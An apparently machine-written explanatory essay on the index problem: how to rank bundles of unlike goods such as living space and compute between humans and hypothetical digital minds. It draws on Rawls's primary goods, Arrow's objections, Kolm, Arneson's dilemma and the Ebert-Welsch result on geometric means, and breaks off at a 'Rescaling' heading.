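# The index problem: comparing bundles of different resources across unlike minds

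## What an index of resources does

The index problem is the problem of ranking shares of resources when the shares consist of different goods. Suppose a human has a house and a regular supply of food, and a digital mind (a mind that runs on computer hardware) has processors and storage. Square metres, meals and gigabytes have no common unit, so adding them up can't show which share is larger. Somebody has to decide how much each good counts relative to the others, and a human and a digital mind would probably decide differently.

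The problem also arises without computers. *The Choice of Index Number* (Reddy and Plener, 2006) gives the example of asking whether economic activity is greater in Germany or in France, which produce different mixes of things. The philosopher John Rawls faced the same problem when he proposed to compare citizens by their holdings of several all-purpose goods, including income, powers and opportunities. But the people in both examples all need food, sleep and shelter, so they could conceivably agree roughly on how to weight different goods. A human and a digital mind have much less in common, so a weight that looks like a fact about a good may only be the preference of one kind of mind.

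### Bundles, dominance and weights

A bundle is a list of the amounts of different goods that one mind holds. One bundle dominates another when it contains more of every good, and we can then rank the two without weighting the goods. A mind with more space, food, processing power and storage than another has, on the face of it, the larger share. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, in *The Indexing Problem* (2022), uses a slightly wider rule, under which a bundle dominates if it contains at least as much of every good and more of at least one. He places the difficulty in cases where neither bundle dominates, as when one principle of justice would give people more opportunity but less wealth than its rival.

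One mind dominates another when it has more of every good, and this quickly becomes rarer as the number of goods grows. If a separate coin toss for each good decided which of two minds had more of it, one mind would dominate the other in half of cases with two goods, one in eight with four, and one in 512 with ten. Dominance will be even rarer between minds that specialise in different goods, because each accumulates what the other has little use for.

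The remaining cases require a judgement about trade-off rates. A trade-off rate is how much of one good makes up for losing one unit of another, for a given mind or a given index. An index is a rule that produces a single ranking of who has more, based on the bundles alone or on the bundles and their holders' preferences. A weight is the number that sets how much a good counts in the index. The simplest index multiplies the amount of each good by its weight and adds the results. If living space has weight 3 and processing power has weight 1, three extra units of processing power make up for losing one unit of space.

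Mathematics alone cannot determine the weights in an index. Reddy and Plener point out that lists of several numbers can be ordered in more than one way, so whoever builds an index has to choose a way and justify it. They also hold that an index number has no meaning until its maker has said what outcome it is meant to track, and that no formal argument can settle that choice. They write about prices and quantities across countries and years, but this part of their argument applies unchanged to an index for humans and digital minds. Such an index might track market value, the ability to carry out one's plans, or satisfaction, and the ranking of the same two bundles could depend on which one it tracks. The economists Decancq and Lugo open a paper by quoting Sudhir Anand and Amartya Sen, who asked in 1997 that the judgements implicit in weights be made as clear as possible and so open to public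 scrutiny. Those judgements are easy to overlook when everyone who sets the weights is human.

### What each mind would do with the goods

Living space gives humans shelter, warmth and privacy, and food keeps them alive. Humans use compute (processing power) for work, communication and entertainment, and digital storage for records and photographs, but they lived without either for most of history.

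For a digital mind, the order is nearly the reverse. It runs on compute, so it stops without any and can think faster with more. Storage holds its memories, and holds the entire mind while it is switched off. It has no use for food, though electricity plays a similar role, and the only living space it needs is room for a rack of machines. A robot would need more space, but Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects robots to be only a small portion of digital minds and most of the rest to run on servers. Even a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the inner workings of a brain, may not need a physical body. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, note that its senses and movements can belong to a virtual environment. A house in that environment would add to the compute the digital mind needs.

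*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses in detail how far the needs of humans and digital minds could diverge. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than the upkeep of a human brain and body. Housing and transport tend to cost more than the virtual goods that would meet a digital mind's equivalent needs, and a digital mind is not exposed to bad weather, pollution, disease or biological ageing. They give a hypothetical case, not an estimate, in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life.

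Running speed widens the gap between what a digital mind and a human can gain from the same hardware. Because computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, Shulman and Bostrom infer that a digital mind with humanlike abilities could think thousands of times faster than a human, and perhaps millions of times, given enough hardware. They count the benefit of a longer life in subjective time, the time that passes for the mind itself, so a digital mind that lives through a thousand years in one calendar year has gained a thousand years. At low speeds, running twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, and the hardware needed for each further increase rises only near the limits of the technology. Over a wide range of speeds, a digital mind could therefore convert extra compute into extra experienced life at an almost constant rate. A faster computer doesn't give a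 human more subjective time. Shulman and Bostrom also list copying, which increases the number of claimants without changing what each one needs. In *Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accuses them of blurring the distinction between speed and copying.

These differences make "equal shares" ambiguous. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income that goes to both humans and fast-multiplying digital minds. If everyone receives the same sum, it has to fall below what a human needs to survive, towards what a digital mind needs. If payments are instead set to give equal benefit per unit of money, the money goes to the digital minds, because the sum that would buy a human one more day buys a digital mind one more year.

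More recent work on hardware makes the cost comparison less certain than it looked in 2020, at least for emulated brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that an influential 2008 estimate put the requirement for emulating a human brain anywhere between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on how much biological detail the emulation has to reproduce, which is still unknown. The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Going by that number alone, it could run some 1,700 emulations at the bottom of the range, while a single emulation at the top would take more than 500 billion such machines. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a much narrower range for the brain's own processing, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, but adds that the question has no canonical answer. The requirements of a digital mind that doesn't copy a brain may differ from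 all of these figures. So if we weight each good by how much of it a mind needs to get by, we have a fairly firm number for humans but almost nothing to go on for digital minds.

"Compute" is also a bundle, which includes processing power, memory and the connections between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues find that for brains on the scale of a mammal's, memory and the connections between chips are tighter constraints than raw processing power. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of a leading supercomputer of 2004, but only about 540 times the memory. A digital mind short of memory might give up a great many processors for a little more memory, an exchange most humans would hardly notice.

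Shiller thinks it unlikely that compute will strictly limit the number of digital minds, because chip makers will probably be able to meet most of the demand for them. This forecast is about what people will want digital minds for. It doesn't cover how much compute a digital mind would want for itself once it can use compute to run faster. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a paper on preferences in language models, summarises a theory by Hyvärinen that defines suffering as the frustration of failing to reach one's goals for lack of resources. If that is right, a tight limit on compute would itself harm any system that can suffer.

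AI agents now compete for compute in experiments. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) gave one agent just enough server capacity to finish its jobs before a deadline, then added a second agent that could make no progress unless the first gave up places in the queue. Of the five models tested, Grok 4.3 gave up places most readily. The study doesn't provide a trade-off rate for the recipient, because it measures how considerately one model behaves towards another, and the researchers say they can hardly distinguish helping an agent reach its goals from sparing it a bad experience.

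Cassel and colleagues call it "uncertain and contested" whether any existing system has interests. Shiller regards digital minds as largely hypothetical for now. He thinks current systems have interests that count morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' conditions in some non-obvious way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that artificial language agents, a newer type of AI system that is better at long-term planning, do have wellbeing, though it doesn't claim to prove this conclusively.

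It is also unclear who would hold the bundle. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, a prior question is which of the entities associated with a language model is the candidate for moral concern. Shiller describes one model on one cluster of chips that carries on the conversations of a hundred virtual friends. That cluster could count as one large share or as a hundred small ones. The example below assumes, only for the sake of argument, that the digital mind has interests and is one individual with one bundle.

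### The two-mind example

A simplified example has only two goods, living space and compute, with each bundle written as (space, compute). The human values a bundle at 9 × space + compute, and the digital mind values it at space + 9 × compute. Each would therefore want nine units of the less valued good in return for one unit of the other. The human holds (8, 1) and the digital mind holds (1, 8).

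| | The human's bundle (8, 1) | The digital mind's bundle (1, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the human | 73 | 17 |
| Value to the digital mind | 17 | 73 |

The rates are constant for simplicity, but needs don't work that way at the extremes, because no amount of compute makes up for having nowhere to live. Neither bundle dominates the other, so deciding who has more requires weights. If space has weight *a* and compute has weight *b*, the human's bundle scores 8*a* + *b* and the digital mind's scores *a* + 8*b*, a difference of 7(*a* − *b*). The human has the larger share if space has the greater weight, the digital mind does if compute has the greater weight, and they tie if the weights are equal.

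Each formula only ranks the options of one mind, so the two 73s don't show that the human and the digital mind are equally well off. If every value in the digital mind's row were multiplied by ten, its own bundle would stand at 730 and the human's at 170, but it would accept and refuse exactly the same exchanges as before. Shulman and Bostrom make this point about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the standard way to represent an agent's choices among gambles by numbers. Adding a constant to these utilities, or multiplying them by a positive one, changes no choice, so comparing two agents requires some further structure that puts both on a common scale. When no gambles are involved, even squaring the values in the table would leave every choice unchanged. Values in the table can therefore be compared only within a row, and the one solid finding from those comparisons is that each mind prefers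 its own bundle to the other's.

### Three tests of neutrality

Irving Fisher, an American economist, pioneered judging index formulas by whether they pass stated tests. Three such tests can show whether an index for unlike minds favours one kind of mind over another.

The unit test requires that an index's verdict stay the same when the measuring units change. An index that simply adds up the amounts, with a weight of 1 for each good, fails it. In the two-mind example, both bundles add up to 9. Halving the unit of compute changes the figures to (8, 2) for the human and (1, 16) for the digital mind, so the totals become 10 and 17. Halving the unit of space instead makes them 17 and 10, though neither mind has gained or lost anything in either case. An index can pass if its weights change along with the units, so that compute counts half as much per unit when the unit is half as large. But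 the weights then need a basis other than counting one unit of each good equally.

Under the own-preference test, an index must never rank a mind as better off with a bundle that it likes less. Simple addition also fails this test. If each mind's bundle is replaced with (5, 5), the bundle's total rises from 9 to 10, but its value falls from 73 to 50 by each mind's own formula. The test compares two situations of one mind and leaves open which of two minds is better off, so it avoids the problem with the two 73s. Preferences may not deserve this much authority. Reddy and Plener regard economists' habit of equating welfare with satisfying preferences as narrow, and there is more reason for doubt when an engineer has designed the preferences. Still, overriding a mind's preferences requires a reason, and the fact that most humans would want something else is a poor reason when the mind is digital.

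Under the source test, an index may not take a weight, price or reference point from only one kind of mind. The human's formula puts the human ahead, 73 to 17, and the digital mind's formula reverses the result, so either choice favours whoever supplied the weights. Using market prices from an economy where humans do all the buying, or a poverty line based on what a human body needs, also fails the test, though less obviously. The test does not require an index to defer completely to everybody, which Reddy and Plener consider incoherent wherever the agents differ. An index can also pass the test and still be a bad one, for example if its weights are chosen at random and so come from neither kind of mind.

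"Kind" is imprecise in this test, because Shulman and Bostrom expect that some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Weights that humans worked out with one sort of digital mind could still be an imposition on another.

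## Rawls's index of primary goods

John Rawls wanted an index that citizens could share even though they disagree about what makes a life good. His index ranks citizens by their holdings of primary goods, the things they need whatever their plan of life. Several steps of his argument rely on facts about humans that would not hold for digital minds.

### Why Rawls compares goods and not welfare

Rawls introduced primary goods in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and revised the idea in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He thinks it normal in a free society for people to pursue ends too different to measure on one scale. In his example, one part of a society values contemplation, gentleness and the care of nature, another values self-discipline, risk and rivalry, and each finds the other's way of life distasteful. Rawls doesn't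 expect them to agree on who is happier or whose plan of life has more worth, but they could agree that both ways of life require roughly the same means. He lists five kinds: basic liberties such as freedom of thought; freedom of movement and choice of occupation; the powers that come with positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that give citizens a sense of their own worth. An index of such goods also has the advantage of being public, because anyone can look up what the law guarantees or what people earn without examining a citizen's state of mind.

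Under Rawls's index, people with equal shares may be very unequally satisfied. Rawls imagines one person who is content with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If their incomes are equal, he counts their shares as equal. He argues that citizens have some part in forming their own tastes, and that people who adjusted their tastes to the income they could expect shouldn't have less so that those who didn't can have more. This defence depends on people being able to revise what they want. A human can learn to do without wine but not without shelter, and a digital mind can't learn to do without compute. Wanting enough extra compute to think twice as fast might well be an expensive taste, but it would be odd to hold a digital mind responsible for that taste if an engineer had built it in.

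The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a harder case in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). A haemophiliac needed about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be as safe from bleeding as other people, so giving him the same income as them would not make him their equal in any obvious sense. Arrow argued that Rawls would have to add health to the list and then weight it against wealth. In the 1982 essay, Rawls sets such cases aside. He assumes that all citizens have physical and psychological capacities within a normal range, and hopes to extend the theory to special medical needs later, perhaps with the help of Amartya Sen's index of basic capabilities. He adds that if the theory can't handle even the ordinary health needs of people within the normal range, we may have to abandon the idea of primary goods.

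Humans and digital minds have no normal range in common. If digital minds are as cheap to maintain as Shulman and Bostrom expect, every human in a mixed society would be in something like the haemophiliac's position, with a body that costs far more to maintain than a digital mind does. The case that Rawls postponed would then include every human citizen.

### Why the difference principle needs an index

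Rawls's first principle of justice gives everyone the same basic liberties. His second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Applying this last condition, the difference principle, requires knowing who the least advantaged are. Rawls defines them as those with the lowest index of primary goods over a complete life, and he insists on using the same index for everyone.

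If income and wealth were the only goods to compare, a ranking by money would be enough. Rawls often illustrates his principles with this version, which he calls their "simplest form". He accepts that it probably can't settle the choice between private-property democracy and democratic socialism, because that choice involves weighing income against power and self-respect. Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, thought that Rawls had given no adequate directions for constructing the index and replaced it with a partial ordering.

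Rawls's directions for constructing the index are in a passage of *A Theory of Justice* that Fleurbaey (2006) quotes at length in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*. They are mostly reasons why the index problem is smaller than it looks.

Rawls begins by taking liberties and fair opportunity out of the index. They have priority over other goods and everyone has them equally, so nobody needs to weight them against money. Only authority, income and wealth remain. Arrow notes that this priority rests on the empirical judgement that people above a certain level of wealth would not give up any liberty to become richer. Even if the judgement also holds for digital minds, it doesn't help weight living space against compute, since both are material goods. It might also be impossible to separate compute from the liberties. A digital mind can't use its freedom of thought without hardware to think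 with, so the liberty would have to come with some compute. Humans need food to think too, but they need a fairly definite amount. A digital mind can run at many speeds, and it isn't obvious which speed equal freedom of thought would require.

Next, Rawls argues that the index needs exact weights only for the least advantaged. The better-off often have more of every unequally distributed good, and dominance is then enough to show that they are better off. Wolff (2013), in an essay he wrote in 1985, objects that Rawls "assumes away" the index problem by supposing that the people with the least money also have the least power and opportunity. Radical critics of welfare policy had argued that payments to the poor could take away their social and political power. A government may therefore have to choose between giving the least advantaged more income and giving them less income but more power.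 Wolff holds that this is a choice between values, which no rule of prudence can settle.

In a mixed society, dominance can still rule out some candidates for the worst-off position. A magnate with 20 units of space and 20 of compute dominates both the human with (8, 1) and the digital mind with (1, 8), so no index with positive weights could place the magnate last. But dominance doesn't rank the other two, and applying the difference principle requires knowing which of them is worse off. The more that minds specialise in different goods, the more candidates for last place dominance leaves.

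A mistake in the weights would also distort the remedy. Suppose legislators give space a weight of 3 and compute a weight of 1. The human's bundle scores 25 and the digital mind's scores 11, so the digital mind is the least advantaged and society must raise its score. Taking away two units of its compute and giving it one unit of space would change its bundle to (2, 6) and raise its score to 12. But by the digital mind's own formula, the value of its bundle would fall from 73 to 56. The digital mind scores low because it has little space, so more space can raise its score even though it hardly wants any.

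Rawls would set the weights in his index of primary goods by asking which combination of goods it would be rational for a representative member of the least advantaged group to prefer. He admits that the answer relies on intuitive estimates.

### Who represents the least advantaged?

To apply Rawls's rule, we have to identify the least advantaged before we know the weights, which we can't do in the two-mind example. If we use the human's weights, the digital mind is the least advantaged, so the rule requires us to switch to the digital mind's weights. Under those weights the human is the least advantaged, so we have to switch back, and we never settle on either set.

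We could instead treat both minds as one group and give it a single representative. Fleurbaey says that Rawls's suggestion is vague and seems to involve a kind of averaging. The simplest average works as follows, with weights listed in the order (space, compute).

| Source of the weights | Score of the human's bundle | Score of the digital mind's bundle | Least advantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human (9, 1) | 73 | 17 | The digital mind |
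| The digital mind (1, 9) | 17 | 73 | The human |
| Average of the two (5, 5) | 45 | 45 | Tie |
| Average after multiplying the digital mind's formula by ten (9.5, 45.5) | 121.5 | 373.5 | The human |
| Average over one human and nine digital minds (1.8, 8.2) | 22.6 | 67.4 | The human |

The seemingly fair tie in the third row depends on the arbitrary scales we chose for the two formulas. Multiplying the digital mind's formula by ten changes none of its choices, but it shifts the average weights and puts the human last. To avoid this, we would have to know how strong one mind's preferences are compared with the other's.

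Averaging also makes the result depend on how many minds of each kind the group contains. If there are nine digital minds for every human, the humans are again the least advantaged, by a large margin. A digital mind could therefore shift the weights towards its own preferences by copying itself. Averaging over kinds instead of individual minds would prevent this, but someone would then have to decide what counts as a kind.

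Arrow had already made the general objection in 1973 that if there is more than one primary good, weighting them against one another is in principle as difficult as comparing people's welfare, which primary goods were supposed to avoid. The fourth row of the table is an example, because the average has no definite value until someone puts the two minds' preferences on one scale. Arrow added that if Rawls could escape by reducing everything to a single good, utilitarians could do the same and add up amounts of that good instead of utilities. He did grant Rawls one advantage, that applying the difference principle requires knowing only who is worse off than whom, while adding up utilities also requires comparable units.

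Arrow also doubted whether Rawls's wider method could cope with very different people. Rawls derives his principles from an imagined agreement made in the original position, where the parties don't know who they will turn out to be. Arrow suggested that principles acceptable to everyone may be impossible to find when people differ greatly, especially when their experiences are so different that they can never have the same information. He had humans in mind, but his doubt has more force for a party that might turn out to be either a human or a digital mind. Such a party has equal reason to reject an index with the human's weights and one with the digital mind's. Rawls does not require the parties to settle the weights in detail. They agree on the general form of the index and on constraints such as the priority of liberty, and later stages, including legislation, supply the rest. But legislators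 at those stages would know that their society contained two kinds of mind with opposite trade-off rates. Even if they didn't know which kind they belonged to, they would have no reason to choose one kind's weights over the other's.

### Impossibility results

One might try to avoid weights by considering only which of two bundles has more of each good. Results in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many rankings into one, suggest that this approach is unlikely to succeed. *Rawls's Theory of Justice* (Plott, 1978) presented an impossibility result for Rawls's theory. Later work found that the only methods of combining primary goods consistent with Rawls's analysis are very simple and unattractive ones, in which some goods matter radically more than others.

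With two goods, a short argument shows how one good can determine the ranking. Suppose an index has to rank any two bundles, its rankings are consistent with one another, a dominating bundle always ranks higher, and the ranking depends only on which bundle has more of each good. The two bundles to compare are the human's (8, 1) and the digital mind's (1, 8).

If (8, 1) ranks higher, the bundle with more space must rank higher in every such case, however small its lead in space and however far behind it is in compute. If (1, 8) ranks higher, the same is true of the bundle with more compute. The two can't tie, because (1, 8) would then also tie with (9, 2), which likewise has more space and less compute than (1, 8). That would make (8, 1) and (9, 2) tie with each other, but (9, 2) dominates (8, 1).

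Arrow's theorem about voting has the same structure, with voters in place of goods, and shows that one voter dictates the outcome under similar conditions. Rawls accepts something like a dictatorship for liberty, because he holds that no amount of income can make up for a loss of it. A dictatorship of one material good over the others is much harder to defend. If space alone determined the ranking, a mind with 8.1 units of space and no compute would count as having a larger share than a mind with 8 units of space and a million units of compute. An index can avoid this result by taking account of how much more of a good one bundle contains, but then somebody has to set trade-off rates between the goods.

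### Kolm's fundamental preferences

The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm suggested in 1972 that people who seem to have different preferences really share the same ones. As Rawls reports the argument in the 1982 essay, if two people's preferences differ, something about them must explain the difference, and we can move that into the description of what they are choosing between. Once the description covers everything that makes people's preferences differ, everybody has the same "fundamental preference" over complete situations. Kolm thought that such a preference, shared by all human beings, would amount to human nature.

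Following Arrow, Rawls writes a person's level of wellbeing as *w* = *u*(*x*, *y*), where *x* lists the person's circumstances, including goods and rights, and *y* lists the person's own features, such as abilities, desires and final ends. The function *u* is the same for everyone. If such a function existed, it would solve the index problem even for humans and digital minds. Both could agree that more compute matters greatly to a mind that runs on it, and more space to a mind with a body.

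They would also have to agree on whether it's better to be a human with (8, 1) or a digital mind with (1, 8), and Kolm's procedure doesn't include a way to decide. Rawls notes that Kolm himself called the step of moving the differences into the description tautological. Arrow proposed that people make such comparisons through extended sympathy, by imagining that they have another person's circumstances and features. A rich human can do this well enough to judge that a poor one would benefit more from an extra dollar. We have less reason to trust a human who imagines being a digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster, or a digital mind that imagines being hungry.

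Rawls rejects the shared preference for a different reason. People who held it would not be committed to any ends of their own. They would be ready to give up any conviction or attachment if doing so promised a higher value of *u*, and Rawls calls them "bare persons". Arrow also worried that reducing people to a list of qualities denies their individuality. A digital mind that could edit its own desires might come closer to being a bare person than any human could, but this wouldn't make the idea more attractive to minds that value their attachments.

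Rawls's index has the form *g* = *f*(*x*, *p*). The constant *p* replaces the features of the individual, *y*, and describes what all citizens have in common as free and equal persons who cooperate over a complete life. Differences in people's ends and in their capacity for satisfaction therefore can't affect the result. Rawls concedes that an economist may see such an index as "ad hoc patchwork", but replies that it was never meant to measure a psychological quantity. He describes the choice of an index as "a moral and practical problem". The resulting shares need to fit people's sense of justice only closely enough to keep them cooperating willingly.

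This reply removes one ground for complaint, since nobody has to discover the true weights if none exist. Fleurbaey still considers it an insufficient answer to Arrow, because citizens have to choose some weights and need reasons for choosing them. Humans have roughly similar needs, which narrows the range of weights they would tolerate. A human and a digital mind whose trade-off rates run in opposite directions might find no weights that both could tolerate.

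### Arneson's dilemma

In 1990 the philosopher Richard Arneson argued that any choice of weights defeats the purpose of Rawls's theory. Fleurbaey presents the argument roughly as follows.

1. An index of primary goods either uses the same weights for everyone or adjusts the weights to each person's preferences.
2. If it uses the same weights for everyone, it judges people with unusual preferences by someone else's conception of a good life. This is a kind of perfectionism, the view that some ways of life are better whatever the people living them prefer.
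3. If it adjusts the weights to each person's preferences, it measures how well people satisfy those preferences, and the theory turns into one about welfare.
4. So an index of primary goods leads either to perfectionism or to welfarism, and Rawls wanted to avoid both.

Rawls could resist the second premise. He says that his index is meant to settle which claims on social resources are appropriate, not to measure how good anyone's life is, and that citizens are responsible for adapting their plans to the share they can expect. Common weights are easier to defend when the people they fit badly can adapt. His reply is therefore reasonable when somebody complains that the index ignores their love of fine wine, but poor when a digital mind scores well because it has plenty of living space, yet can't afford the compute to run.

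The economist John Roemer disputed the third premise in 1996. He pointed out that an index can rank each person's possible bundles exactly as that person would and still not measure welfare. The two-mind example allows for such an index, because each mind's formula ranks only its own options. The rule for comparing the two minds has to come from another source, which could be a principle of fairness. Roemer said that Rawlsians would have to find an index of this kind and justify it without calling some plans of life superior to others. He didn't provide one, but Fleurbaey gives an example that uses each person's own preferences to compare their situation with a fixed reference bundle.

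Another proposal is to keep the index about resources but weight primary goods by the freedom they give the worst-off. It splits the problem into two questions: which rates of substitution between goods are acceptable, and which of those are feasible in practice. Under plausible assumptions about social institutions, giving the worst-off the greatest freedom would probably require a balanced combination of primary goods, although this needs more empirical work. Balance makes sense for people who all need a little of everything, but the human and the digital mind in the two-mind example each prefer their own bundle to the balanced bundle (5, 5). If freedom means being able to carry out one's own plans, both would presumably have less of it with (5, 5). If it means something else, the proposal needs an explanation of why that kind of freedom should matter equally to both.

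### Is compute a primary good?

Most of the difficulties so far come from assuming that one list of goods suits everybody. Compute doesn't clearly belong on a human's list, and food doesn't belong on a digital mind's. Either could still be valuable to a mind that sells it, but then it counts as wealth, and its worth depends on what others will pay.

Rawls derives the list from a conception of citizens as persons with two moral powers, not from a survey of what people happen to want. The powers are a sense of justice and the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. A digital mind could conceivably have both, in which case it would fit that conception as well as a human does and would have a strong claim to the basic liberties. But Rawls also says that the list presupposes general facts about human wants and abilities, the phases of human life and what people need to grow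 up. These facts determine which material things the moral powers depend on, and they don't hold for a mind that runs on a server and doesn't age. The idea of a complete life, over which Rawls measures everyone's share, has no obvious meaning for such a mind either.

In a passage of *Political Liberalism* (1993) that Fleurbaey quotes, Rawls supposes that all citizens have plans of life that require roughly the same kind of primary goods. Without assumptions like this, he writes, "the index problem is known to be insoluble." He was responding favourably to Sen's suggestion that an index is easier to construct the more people agree on how to rank bundles. The human and the digital mind in the two-mind example agree on very little except that they want more of both goods.

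A list of primary goods with broad headings might still apply to both humans and digital minds, since both need energy, physical security, and somewhere to exist. A heading such as "upkeep" would cover a human's meals and a digital mind's electricity. Comparing how much upkeep each had would still require a common unit, and kilowatt-hours, dollars, and months of continued life would each give a different answer.

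## The list of goods, their units and the formula

Before setting weights, whoever builds an index lists the goods, chooses a unit for each, perhaps rescales the measurements, and picks a formula to combine them. Each of these seemingly technical choices can reverse the ranking of two bundles.

### Adding and multiplying

Suppose bundle A contains 40 square metres of living space and 2 petaFLOP/s of compute (one petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second), and bundle B contains 10 square metres and 20 petaFLOP/s. Simple addition fails the unit test here too, because it ranks A higher if compute is measured in petaFLOP/s and B higher if it is measured in teraFLOP/s, a unit a thousand times smaller.

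Multiplying the numbers avoids the reversal, because the smaller unit makes both products a thousand times larger. The square root of the product of two numbers is their geometric mean.

| | Bundle A | Bundle B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, compute in petaFLOP/s | 42 | 30 | A |
| Sum, compute in teraFLOP/s | 2,040 | 20,010 | B |
| Geometric mean, compute in petaFLOP/s | 8.9 | 14.1 | B |
| Geometric mean, compute in teraFLOP/s | 283 | 447 | B |

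Real statistics can reverse in the same way. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* uses Dutch pollution figures for 1980 and 1985, when sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare and phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have declined. Expressing phosphorus as the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage multiplies its figures by ten, and the average then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls with either unit.

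Both kinds of mean can also give the goods unequal weights. If a bundle contains *s* units of space and *c* units of compute, and space has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the two formulas are:

- weighted arithmetic mean: *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *c*
- weighted geometric mean: *s*ʷ × *c*¹⁻ʷ

Under the arithmetic mean, *w*/(1 − *w*) units of compute make up for losing one unit of space, whatever the bundle contains. Under the geometric mean, the trade-off rate for small changes is *w*/(1 − *w*) × *c*/*s*, so a unit of space counts for more when a mind has little space and a lot of compute. At this second rate, with equal weights, a square metre is worth 0.05 petaFLOP/s to the holder of A and 2 petaFLOP/s to the holder of B.

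Index makers often overlook these rates. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, quote the OECD's advice to give more weight to more significant components, but show that weights in a weighted sum can only be trade-off rates, which change with the units, and not measures of significance. In their example, a country can offset a loss of one percentage point of protected species with 100 million euros of national income, or with 100 euros per person if the index uses income per head. The ratio between the weights on species and income differs by a factor of a million between the two versions, even though species are equally important in both. Similarly, a committee of humans and digital minds could agree that space and compute are equally important and still have no weights for adding them up.

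### The result of Ebert and Welsch

*Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) defines a statement about measurements as meaningful if it stays true, or stays false, under every permissible change of scale. The unit test applies this requirement to an index's rankings. "This room is twice as large as that one" is meaningful because switching from square feet to square metres doesn't change whether it is true. It is not meaningful to say that 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice as warm as 40, because the same temperatures in Celsius are 26.67 and 4.44.

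Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which indices give meaningful rankings. For goods like space and compute, the result applies under these conditions:

1. The amounts are all greater than zero.
2. Each good has a natural zero, and its unit can change independently of the other units.
3. The index ranks any two bundles, and its rankings are consistent with one another.
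4. More of any good always raises a bundle's rank.
5. The ranking is continuous, so tiny changes in the amounts never make it jump.

Every index that meets these conditions and gives the same ranking in all units ranks bundles exactly as some weighted geometric mean does.

Suppose an index of space and compute must rank bundles the same way whatever the units, and it ranks one bundle equal to another with twice the space and a quarter of the compute. Changing the units can turn the amounts in the first bundle into any other positive numbers, and the two bundles must still tie. So doubling the space must make up for quartering the compute in every bundle. Only a weighted geometric mean has fixed proportional trade-offs of this kind, and in this example it must give space twice the weight of compute.

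The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A has four times as much space as B, and B has ten times as much compute as A, so A is ahead when 4ʷ is greater than 10¹⁻ʷ, which happens when w, the weight of space, exceeds about 0.62. A human would probably want a weight above that and a digital mind one below it, so they would rank A and B differently in any units. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they imply that doubling a mind's compute always matters as much as doubling its living space, which is false for most humans and most digital minds. The weights could come from market prices or from surveys of the minds themselves.

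Roberts and colleagues also distinguish a meaningful statement from a useful or legitimate one. A useful statement serves the decision at hand, and a legitimate one respects the social and legal constraints on it. An index with purely human weights could be meaningful in their sense, but digital minds would still have good reason to reject it.

### What the geometric mean costs

The requirement that all amounts be positive excludes many comparisons between unlike minds. If the list includes food and a digital mind has none, its geometric mean is zero however much compute it has, so it would rank below a human with even a tiny amount of every good on the list.

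Statisticians have run into the same difficulty with countries. According to Anand's *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018), when the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced an index of gender inequality, it entered 0.1 percent instead of zero for countries with no women in parliament. Anand asks why it didn't use 0.01 or 0.001 percent. The choice matters because a geometric mean is very sensitive to small numbers. In an index of four equally weighted goods, replacing a digital mind's missing food with 0.001 units instead of 0.1 would cut its score by more than two-thirds.

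Whether a quantity has a natural zero also matters. Everyday temperature scales have none, since Celsius and Fahrenheit start from different points. Welsch reports that if each quantity's unit and zero point can change independently, a continuous index can be meaningful only if it follows one quantity and ignores the rest. The same is true of an index that combines temperature with a quantity like weight or floor area. An index of living conditions therefore couldn't meaningfully combine a home's size with its temperature unless its makers first fixed a temperature scale.

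More seriously, when minds specialise, the formula can give a higher score to a bundle they value less. In the two-mind example, the equal-weight geometric mean scores the human's (8, 1) and the digital mind's (1, 8) at about 2.83 each and (3, 3) at 3. Replacing either mind's bundle with (3, 3) would therefore raise its score, although by that mind's own formula the value would fall from 73 to 30. Simple addition also fails the own-preference test, but it ranks (3, 3) below the original bundles, with a score of 6 against 9. The geometric mean gives the most credit for whatever a mind has least of, which for a specialised mind is what it has least use for. At the human's (8, 1), it counts a unit of space as worth an eighth of a unit of compute, while the human would want nine units of compute in exchange.

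Sometimes the weights can come from science, and no special formula is necessary. Phosphorus and nitrogen both cause eutrophication, the overfeeding of water and soil with plant nutrients. A kiloton of phosphorus has about ten times the effect of a kiloton of nitrogen, so an index can add them with weights of 10 and 1 and adjust the weights whenever a unit changes. One could probably convert memory into processing power for a particular digital mind similarly, by measuring how much faster it runs with more of each. But this method requires that the goods share an effect, and extra compute doesn't affect a human the way it affects a digital mind.

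### Rescaling

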